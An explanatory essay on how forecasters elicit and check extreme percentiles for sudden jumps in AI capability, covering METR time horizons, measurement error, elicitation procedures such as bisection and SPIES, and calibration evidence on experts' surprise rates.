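# Eliciting extreme percentiles for sudden jumps in AI capability

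## What does a 1st or 5th percentile of AI progress mean?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence usually reach the public as single numbers, such as the year human-level AI will arrive or the score an AI system will get on a test by next December. Each number summarises a range of outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible, some slower and some much faster. People who have to prepare for powerful AI systems care about the fast end, because a safeguard that is ready on the median date comes too late half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, compares the problem with defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. The comparison is fair up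 to a point, but how much to spend on an unlikely scenario still depends on how unlikely it is, and a 5% chance justifies more spending than a 0.1% chance.

### Two ways to state one tail

A percentile (or quantile) is the value below which a forecaster puts a given share of their probability. If a commuter thinks that one in twenty drives to work takes less than 30 minutes, then 30 minutes is the 5th percentile of their travel time. The 50th percentile, or median, might be 40 minutes and the 95th might be 70 minutes.

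A question about AI progress can fix a level of capability and ask for the date, or fix a date and ask for the capability. Let T be the first date on which any system reaches level c, and let M be the highest level that any system has reached by date d. If some system has reached c by d, then the best level so far is at least c, and the reverse holds too. So the two probabilities are equal:

P(T ≤ d) = P(M ≥ c)

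When that probability is 5%, d is the 5th percentile of the arrival date and c is the 95th percentile of capability at d. The *fast tail* is the part of a forecast where progress is unusually quick, so it covers low percentiles for dates and high percentiles for capability. A "5% fast-tail forecast" is therefore a 5th percentile for dates and a 95th for capability, and a "1% forecast" is a 1st or a 99th. The equality holds only if M is a record (a system that its developer later withdraws still counts) and both sides use the same test and pass rule. It follows from logic, but people's actual answers may well violate it.

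A forecast reviewed in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates the conversion. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the "time horizon" of the best AI system at the end of that year. A time horizon is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. This means a 20% chance of 40 hours or more, so the end of 2026 is the 20th percentile of Cotra's arrival date for a 40-hour horizon.

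Those three numbers don't determine the far tail. A normal distribution on the logarithm of hours, fitted to Cotra's median and 80th percentile, puts the 95th percentile at about 65 hours and the 99th at about 98. A Laplace distribution on the same log scale, which has heavier tails, fits the same two points but gives 87 and 213 hours. Its estimate is a third higher at the 95th percentile and more than twice as high at the 99th. Anyone who wants a 1% figure has to ask the forecaster for it directly or assume a distribution, in which case the figure depends mostly on that assumption.

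### Whose probability it is

A percentile is a point in one forecaster's probability distribution, but it is easy to confuse with the spread of different people's best guesses. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, and that a question's framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

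Suppose twenty experts each give a median date for some capability, and the earliest is 2028. The group's average probability that the capability arrives by 2028 need not be 5%, even though only one expert in twenty has a median that early. That expert gives it a 50% chance. If the other nineteen each give it 10%, the average is 12%; if they each give it 0%, the average is 2.5%. The medians are the same in both cases, so a survey that collects only medians cannot show which case holds.

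A single outcome can't show whether a 5% forecast was right, because the event either happens or doesn't. Forecasts are usually judged by *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over many events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance, about one in twenty occurs. For percentiles, the matching measure is the *surprise rate*, the share of questions whose true answer falls outside the stated extreme percentiles. It should be 10% for a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and 2% for a range from the 1st to the 99th, with half of the surprises on the fast side. A low surprise rate doesn't by itself show skill, because a forecaster can get one by giving absurdly wide ranges. Few AI forecasts have resolved so far, which Sarma and colleagues name as one of the field's main weaknesses.

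### Scales of capability

A forecast of how far AI will progress needs a scale. The percentage of benchmark questions a system answers correctly is the obvious one, but it represents tails poorly because scores cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster with a median of 90% and a 95th percentile of 98% seems to allow for little progress beyond the median, yet the error rate at the 95th percentile is 2%, a fifth of the 10% at the median.

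Converting scores to log-odds removes the compression near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, with no upper limit. A range of 2 units either side of a 90% median runs from 55% to 98.5%. The fast side covers 8.5 percentage points and the slow side 35, though both are the same distance in log-odds. The asymmetry reverses near zero, where 2 units either side of a 2% median gives a range from 0.3% to 13%, so the fast side covers 11 points and the slow side less than 2.

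Log-odds are still a convention. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. The logistic curve that converts scores into capability fixes the size of the units by assumption, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well. Lewis thinks the choice of curve doesn't much change the broad picture of progress. This is less reassuring for extreme percentiles, because S-shaped curves that agree in the middle can diverge near scores of 0 and 100. Faulty questions also lower the maximum score, so a perfect system scores 98% if 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong.

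The time horizon avoids a fixed top mark by measuring tasks in human time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Systems then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, a logistic curve for each system that relates success to task length:

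log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the task's length, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can run unattended. It also varies with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than for software.

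Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters work with their logarithm and count progress in doublings. Lewis points out that in plain hours, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to its successor Opus 4.6 (about 12) is a larger advance than everything before Opus 4.5 put together. But doublings are not equal steps either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

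Some forecasts use inputs instead. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Effective compute* adjusts that total for better algorithms, so that equal amounts imply roughly equal capability. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ with the old one. A log scale suits this measure as well, since gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. One weakness is that the multiplier for better algorithms can differ between small and large runs and from task to task. Effective compute is also still an input, so forecasters must separately predict what a system trained with it will be able to do.

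### Measurement error near the ceiling

The longest tasks in the set limit how long a time horizon can be measured. When a system succeeds at most of them, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A March 2026 analysis by METR counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks, where they matter most. METR (2026) notes that in the January version of the set, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, that interval spans about two years of progress.

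The estimated horizon also depends on analysis choices. The March analysis replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those few failures had been flattening the fitted curve and shifting its midpoint toward longer tasks. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours.

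The trend in time horizons is much more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is much more reassuring for a median forecast several years out than for a forecast about the next model.

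By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measurement is still difficult. The update's title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and continues that they "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

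Measurement error widens the tail of any forecast of a *reported* horizon. Suppose the normal curve through Cotra's numbers, with its 95th percentile at 65 hours, is a forecast of the true horizon. Independent measurement error as large as Opus 4.6's would then raise the 95th percentile of the published figure to about 103 hours. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a question is about the true horizon or the published one.

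### Jumps and what resembles them

A *jump* is a gain between successive best systems that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Its natural unit is years of progress at the earlier rate. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year, so a system with 3.6 times the horizon that the trend predicts for its date represents a one-year jump.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how the excess is calculated and how sensitive it is to the estimates used. Going from 5 hours to 12 is 1.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the old rate. The releases were two and a half months apart, so the excess is five and a half months. With the 7-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and the same estimate for Opus 4.5, the excess falls to less than a month.

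An apparent jump can be a *measuring artefact*, and statistical noise is only one source. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent time horizons by up to 20% although no system had changed. The speed-up of 2024 appears both in time horizons and in an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Lewis suspects that it may come from a shared artefact, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If so, the two measures do not corroborate each other. A developer can also produce a jump in the public record by holding a model back for a year and then releasing it, where a series of small releases would have shown gradual progress.

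A smooth gain can also look like a jump when it crosses a *pass mark*. According to METR's note on limitations, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A system that improves from 97% to 98.5% on such work goes from useless to useful, and the effect on the world may be abrupt, even though the gain in log-odds is no larger than in going from 50% to 67%. Forecasts of capability and of consequences can therefore have quite different fast tails, so a forecasting question has to specify which one it is about.

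A *lasting change in the growth rate* is harder to distinguish from a jump, because both can produce the same total gain over a single year. If progress runs at double its usual pace for twelve months, capability ends the year where a jump worth one year of progress would have put it. A jump can fall entirely between two safety tests and then leaves a fixed lead over the old trend, while a faster rate shows up gradually and the lead keeps growing. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. Epoch AI tested several measures for a break in the growth rate and found a break in three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no break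 in another measure, but that test had little power to detect one because it had only about a year of earlier data.

The strongest recent evidence also concerns the rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

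If the rate has changed, "years of progress at the old rate" is ambiguous unless we specify the date of the old rate. The step to Opus 4.6 is about three months ahead of the trend at 135 days per doubling, but five and a half months ahead at 196 days. Anthropic's safety policy avoids this ambiguity by defining dramatically accelerated progress as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

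## How are extreme percentiles drawn from experts?

*Elicitation* is structured questioning that turns a person's judgment into probabilities or percentiles. In most standard procedures, an analyst rather than the expert estimates the 1st and 99th percentiles, usually by fitting a curve to the expert's less extreme answers. The analyst may therefore influence the far tail more than the expert does.

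### The main procedures

The facilitator can question experts in two formats. In the *fixed-probability format*, the facilitator gives a probability and the expert supplies the value ("what score does AI have a 5% chance of exceeding?"). In the *fixed-value format*, the facilitator gives a value and the expert supplies the probability of exceeding it ("what is the chance that the score exceeds 80%?").

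| Procedure | What the expert gives | Where a 1st or 99th percentile comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct percentiles | Values at chosen percentiles, often the 5th, 50th and 95th | The expert, if the facilitator asks for it; otherwise a fitted curve |
| Bisection | Median and quartiles | A fitted curve |
| Tertiles | Median and the cut points between three equally likely intervals | A fitted curve |
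| Roulette | Ten to twenty chips, placed in bins | A fitted curve |
| Four-step question | Lowest value, highest value, best guess, confidence in the range | Stretching the expert's range |
| SPIES | A percentage for every bin | The outermost bins |

Asking experts for percentiles directly needs the least explanation. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend this for continuous quantities and say three percentiles are typical. Some elicitors ask for more extreme percentiles. In a 2023 assessment of a citrus pest, the European Food Safety Authority elicited the 1st and 99th percentiles of the share of infested fruit, along with the median and quartiles. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, use those numbers to compare different curves.

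In bisection, an expert sets quartiles through a series of even bets. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, sets out the steps. The expert gives a feasible range and a median, then divides the range below the median at the point where they would as happily bet £10 on one side as on the other. That point is the lower quartile, and the expert finds the upper quartile in the same way. If the four intervals don't seem equally likely, the expert adjusts them. An analyst then fits a curve from a short list of families, such as the normal, Student-t, beta and gamma distributions, and uses its 5th and 95th percentiles only as feedback for the expert. The expert considers why the quantity is unlikely to be that small or that large, and can still change the answers.

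The tertile method works the same way with three equally likely intervals. Its cut points are closer to the middle, so estimating an extreme percentile requires more extrapolation. On a normal curve, the 99th percentile is 5.4 times as far from the median as the upper tertile and 3.4 times as far as the upper quartile, but only 1.4 times as far as the 95th percentile. Extrapolating to the 99th percentile multiplies any error in the elicited distance by the same factor.

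In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the range into about ten bins and the expert distributes chips among them. Placing three of twenty chips in a bin gives it a 15% probability. Dstl suggests using ten to twenty chips, so the smallest probability an expert can express is between 5% and 10%. The tails again come from a fitted curve.

Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES) also use bins, but the expert types a percentage for each one. The bins cover every possible outcome without overlapping (Hu and Simmons, 2023). In the version Haran tested in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, the percentages must total 100. The analyst can then compute a range at any confidence level, for example by cutting 5% of the probability from each end to get a 90% range. The expert never states a percentile but can put 1% in an outer bin, which isn't possible with twenty chips.

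The four-step question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). The facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and, last, how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. The question is now part of IDEA, a protocol in which experts answer privately, discuss their reasons and then answer privately again. Since experts choose different confidence levels, analysts rescale the ranges to a common level, usually in proportion. To turn an 80% range into a 98% range, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 98/80, or about 1.2. For a normal distribution, the right factor is 1.8. The proportional rule introduces little error when the adjustment is small, but it is a poor way to get a 1st or 99th percentile.

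A facilitator can check any of these answers with bets. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes one version. The expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a spinning wheel stops in its shaded sector. The facilitator resizes the sector until the expert has no preference, and the shaded share of the wheel is then the expert's probability. Tracing a whole distribution this way takes many bets and tires people, but checking one tail probability takes only a few. But a 1% sector is less than four degrees wide, and an expert may struggle to tell it from a 2% sector.

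### One question through two procedures

One example is the longest time horizon that METR will have published by May 8, 2027, at an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, 2026. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach about 11 hours a year later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, but for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon grew that fast, it would reach about 33 hours by the same date.

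Suppose an expert answers by bisection in May 2026. The expert sets the median at 16 hours, between the two trends, then divides the lower half at 8 hours and the upper half at 32. Both quartiles differ from the median by a factor of two, so the analyst fits a normal curve to the logarithm of hours. The fitted curve puts the 95th percentile at 87 hours and the 99th at 175.

The feedback step then shows that the curve's 5th percentile is 3.0 hours. This is below the existing record, so it must be an error, since a record cannot fall. The expert can correct the slow half of the curve by moving the probability below the record to values above 3.1 hours. This change doesn't affect the fast tail as long as half the probability stays below 16 hours.

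Dstl's guide suggests asking for the "most likely" value instead of the median, to avoid confusing the expert. The two are the same for a symmetric distribution, but the distribution of hours in this example has a long upper tail. On the fitted curve, the most likely value is under 6 hours, about a third of the median. A facilitator who recorded it as the median would lower the whole forecast by more than a factor of two.

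Now suppose the same expert has twenty chips, each representing a 5% probability, and seven bins: up to 4 hours, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, 32 to 64, 64 to 128, and above 128. Five chips go above 32 hours to match the upper quartile. If the expert's beliefs follow the fitted curve, the probabilities are about 16% for 32 to 64 hours, 7% for 64 to 128 and 2% for above 128. Three chips fit the first of these bins and one fits the second. If the last chip goes in the top bin, that bin's probability rises from 2% to 5% and the 95th percentile is 128 hours. If it goes in the 64 to 128 bin instead, the top bin's probability falls to zero and the 95th percentile is about 90 hours, provided the analyst spreads each bin's probability evenly on a log scale.

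With SPIES, the expert could type 2%. But the 99th percentile would still be somewhere above 128 hours, in a bin with no upper limit, and finding it would take more bins at the top. Adding bins can distort the answers, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see.

### What the fitted curve adds

Quartiles constrain the far tail no more than Cotra's three numbers did. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2018) considers an expert whose median and quartiles match a normal distribution exactly. The same three values also match a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still. Software that picks the best fit therefore has no basis for choosing among the three distributions.

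The imaginary expert's quartiles of 8, 16 and 32 hours show how much this matters. In the table, the gamma curve is defined over hours and matches these quartiles only approximately, while the other two curves are defined over the logarithm of hours and match them exactly.

| Fitted curve | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 51 hours | 66 hours | 100 hours |
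| Normal on the log scale | 60 hours | 87 hours | 175 hours |
| Student-t on the log scale, five degrees of freedom | 65 hours | 109 hours | 396 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the 99th percentile is just over four working weeks on the normal curve and about ten on the Student-t. Neither figure is implausible enough for the expert to reject immediately. Feedback does rule out the Cauchy curve, which puts the 99th percentile at about 60 billion hours, or nearly seven million years.

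Asking for the 90th percentile as well doesn't help much. The normal and Student-t curves differ there by only five hours, and few experts could say whether their value is 60 or 65. Gosling argues more generally that if each reported percentile may be off by 2.5 points and each value by a small amount, practically any symmetric curve with a single peak fits the 10th and 90th percentiles along with the quartiles. Imprecision matters even when everyone agrees on the curve. The normal curve's 99th percentile rises from 175 hours to 237 if the expert's upper quartile is really their 72.5th percentile, and falls to 135 if it is really their 77.5th.

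The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the main sources of expert forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. For a continuous quantity, the researchers typically ask only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then fit a beta distribution if the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a benchmark score does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one of them. They warn that results "might be less reliable in the tails", because everything outside the quartiles is extrapolated.

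The gamma curve in the table imitates that procedure, and it gives the lowest 99th percentile of the three. An expert who thought 300 hours had a 1% chance could not express that in three quartile answers. LEAP's quartiles are good evidence about what its experts think is fairly likely, but a 1% figure computed from them depends on a choice of curve that the experts never saw. A similar issue arises with the 2023 survey of AI authors. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* works with a probability curve for each respondent and examines how analysis choices affect the published forecast.

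An extra question can reduce the problem. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest that after fitting a curve, the facilitator ask for a percentile outside the original three. If the expert's answer is more extreme than the curve implies, the analyst switches to a family of curves with heavier tails. If the imaginary expert gave a 99th percentile near 175 hours, that would support the normal curve, while an answer near 400 hours would support the Student-t. Analysts who want to match more answers can use the *metalog*, a flexible curve that can be fitted to more than a dozen percentiles, although the fit is only approximate for some sets of answers.

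### Whether to ask for extremes at all

That check reintroduces a kind of question that many elicitors try to avoid. Dstl, drawing on a standard textbook, says that elicitors don't usually ask for the 1st and 99th percentiles. People judge medians and proportions much better than tails, partly because they can think of few comparisons for unlikely events. Some of the evidence on proportions comes from laboratory tasks, such as a 1961 experiment in which people saw grids of red and blue squares for a few seconds each and estimated the share of red. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth. But those people were summarising something they had just seen. Dstl concedes that its own experts have no such data, and neither does anyone forecasting next year's AI systems.

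Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, accept that calibration tends to get worse as percentiles become more extreme. But in their experience, experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge, so Alhussain and Oakley lean towards questions that experts are comfortable answering. They asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles in an example about how long it takes to translate pages of text.

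Dstl's own trial offers some support for this. Four analysts used bisection to estimate the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford, and at first they struggled to understand what the lower and upper quartiles meant. The sample is very small, but the difficulty is easy to believe, since people are much more used to wondering how high a cost could realistically go than which cost has a 25% chance of being too low. However, an expert may find the 95th percentile easy because they hear it as "a high but realistic value", and then give a number that is really their 85th.

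The calibration evidence supports avoiding direct questions about extremes less strongly than it first appears to. It shows that directly stated extremes are often wrong, but extremes extrapolated from central judgments can be wrong too. Suppose the imaginary expert's beliefs follow the normal curve, and the value they state as their 99th percentile is really their 95th. They would then state 87 hours instead of 175, which is off by a factor of two. Replacing the gamma curve with the Student-t changes the extrapolated answer by a factor of four. At the 95th percentile, the same replacement changes it by a factor of only about 1.7, so the case for relying on central judgments is stronger for a 5% forecast than for a 1% forecast.

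For a 1% forecast, it seems best to elicit the quartiles and fit a curve to them, ask the expert directly for the extreme, and investigate any large gap between the two values. A proper test would compare direct and fitted 1% values from the same experts on many questions with known answers. When Hanea and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they knew of no experiment designed solely to compare ways of asking.

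### Experiments on the format of the question

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) who estimated rates of infectious disease, and one with 34 ecologists and biologists who estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. This shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3) was much smaller than in earlier research. In the two later studies, the four-step question produced less overconfidence than a three-point version without the final question about confidence. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. An 80% range runs only from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so these results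 don't show that stretching the range to 98% would work.

The results for SPIES are mixed. Haran found in six experiments that the method reduced *overprecision*, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow for what one knows, and sometimes eliminated it. The proposed reason is that filling in every bin makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. But in most of ten studies by Hu and Simmons, people who first filled in a whole distribution became more overconfident in their predictions of sports results or other participants' preferences. These findings don't strictly conflict, since Haran looked at whether ranges were wide enough and Hu and Simmons at how sure people were of a single prediction. Still, they count against assuming that a fuller set of bins makes people more cautious in general.

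Another approach doesn't ask experts for numerical estimates. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices in a computer program, which builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments covering perceptual tasks, general knowledge and forecasting, this method produced much less overconfident ranges and more accurate best guesses than eight procedures that require direct estimates. However, the range has no stated probability, so an analyst who needs extreme percentiles must still decide whether it is a 90% range or a 98% one.

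The largest direct comparison of the two basic formats is a 2024 conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They recruited 1,147 people online. Over several surveys, participants answered five sets of six forecasting questions, such as what the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble would be on May 31, 2024. In the percentile format, people gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins. In the fifth survey, each person answered the two sets from their first survey again, with the formats swapped.

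People's accuracy was much more consistent when they gave percentiles than when they gave probabilities. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people who do well on one question also do well on the others, ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for percentiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for probabilities. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for percentiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in the first and fifth for percentiles and 17% for probabilities. This is a strong reason to ask for percentiles when using a short test to find good forecasters.

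The case for using percentiles to measure tails is weaker. Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, and their simulations show that the probability rule gives people similar scores when a question turns out as expected. Part of the gap in consistency may therefore come from the scoring. They also don't report how often the true value fell outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, which matters because a person can consistently give ranges that are too narrow.

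Some participants misunderstood the percentile format. Their five values ran in reverse order, or rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if the participants were drawing the distribution instead of listing points along it. A survey program can catch these errors by rejecting a 95th percentile that is lower than the 75th, but it will miss anyone who gives five rising numbers without understanding what a 5% chance means.

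## How often does the truth fall outside people's extreme percentiles?

Researchers have been checking people's extreme percentiles against known answers since 1969. In most of the groups they tested, the truth fell outside the stated range far more often than it should have. The size of the error depends on the questions, the procedure and the feedback people get.

### Students and general knowledge

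*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1969) tested students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. The students gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values for each of ten quantities, such as the share of students who preferred bourbon to scotch. Four groups of students received different instructions for the extreme values. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review, lists the results.

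| Extremes the students gave | Answers | Surprise rate | Rate if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum possible" values | 700 | 47% | not defined |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | 700 | 38% | not defined |

The stated probability made little difference to how often the students' ranges missed the truth. Students asked for a range with a 0.2% chance of missing should have given much wider ranges than those asked for a 2% chance, but the two groups missed about equally often, as did the groups given no probability. The students seem to have given values that felt extreme, regardless of the probability stated.

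Their quartiles were also too close together, but less so than their extreme percentiles. In two other groups, which gave 1,670 answers before any training, 33% of the true values fell between the quartiles instead of 50%, and 39% fell outside the 1st and 99th percentiles. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges between the quartiles should have been 1.6 times as wide and the extreme ranges 2.7 times as wide.

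Fitting a curve to people's quartiles should in theory produce fewer surprises than asking for their extremes directly, but it did not in a small trial. A normal curve through quartiles that narrow would give a surprise rate of about 14%, not 39%. But when Alpert and Raiffa fitted beta curves to a few students' quartiles, on questions about proportions, the surprise rate was no lower than for the extremes the same students had stated.

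Stretching everyone's range by the same factor doesn't reliably correct the ranges. Alpert and Raiffa warn, in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), that the errors varied a lot between questions and between individuals.

Later experiments mostly found the same thing. Lichtenstein and colleagues put the usual surprise rate for a range from the 1st to the 99th percentile at 20% to 50%. In a 1973 experiment, the closest to forecasting from a trend, 31 people predicted 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index in December 1970. They had extensive historical data in front of them, yet their surprise rate was 42%. For 11 of the quantities, they could have avoided every surprise by giving the lowest and highest past values as their extremes. The other three had risen or fallen steadily, and any simple extrapolation would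 have come close to the truth. People did badly despite having the data because they overrode it with their own, worse expectations.

Surprise rates are lower on some kinds of question. When students estimated how many of their fellow students had given a certain answer about themselves, the rate was 10% with five percentiles and 7% with seven. Alpert and Raiffa's students also did better on their two questions of this kind, with a rate of 17%.

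The surprise rate also depends on the procedure. In the same experiment on fellow students, it was 8% when people gave the quartiles before the extremes and 16% when they gave the extremes first. But asking people to check their quartiles can make their estimates worse. Two researchers urged 37 graduate students to make sure that the range between their quartiles held half the probability. Most of those who adjusted the range narrowed it, and the group's surprise rate at the extremes was 47%. Bisection includes a similar check, so a facilitator should watch whether the expert widens or narrows the range.

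The largest difference between procedures came from changing the format. In a 1975 experiment, the surprise rate was 34% for people who stated percentiles and only 5% for people who gave probabilities for values the experimenters chose. Each group had just seven to nine members, and the chosen values may have hinted at the true answers. Nobody knows the answers to AI questions in advance, so chosen values can't reveal them, but they can still mislead the people answering.

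### Working experts in their own fields

Results from students answering almanac questions may not apply to specialists. The best evidence on specialists comes from studies that use the Classical Model, Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts by their performance. Experts first answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and then the questions of real interest. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49 of these studies, with 530 experts, 580 seed questions and 6,864 answers. Their subjects include volcanic eruptions, sea-level rise, errors by air traffic controllers and antimicrobial resistance. In all but two studies, the outermost percentiles were the 5th and 95th.

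The Classical Model tests each expert by counting how many true values fall in each interval between the stated percentiles. With the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the four intervals. The test statistic measures the departure from those shares:

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the observed share in interval i, and pᵢ the expected share. Analysts compare the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert fails at the 5% level if the result exceeds 7.8.

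This test is lenient when there are only about ten seed questions, as in many of the studies. Suppose two true values fall below an expert's 5th percentile, two above the 95th, and three in each of the two middle intervals. The expert's surprise rate is 40% instead of the expected 10%, but the test statistic is 6.2, so the expert passes. A fifth surprise among the ten would raise the statistic to 10.6, and the expert would fail.

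Even so, only 27% of the 530 experts pass. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) had earlier reported that 133 out of 516 passed, with one or two acceptable experts in most studies. Much of the failure comes from the tails of the experts' ranges. Rongen and colleagues found too many true values there, and about 60% of the experts pass two other tests that are less sensitive to the tails.

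Experts differ widely in accuracy, by more than chance would explain. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, 1,000 times per study. If all the experts were equally good, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile in Cooke's older data and found that overconfidence also differed significantly between studies and between questions. Because a group's average surprise rate is a poor predictor of any one expert's, seed questions are worth the effort.

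Two other results bear on how far an analyst can repair expert answers. Rongen and colleagues took experts' answers at five percentiles, removed the 25th and 75th, and tried to recover them from the other three. Neither of the two kinds of curve they used could do this well, so there is little reason to trust such curves beyond the last percentile an expert gave. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single best guesses appear to have very fat tails, meaning that a few are enormous, and modestly widening an expert's range may not cover those.

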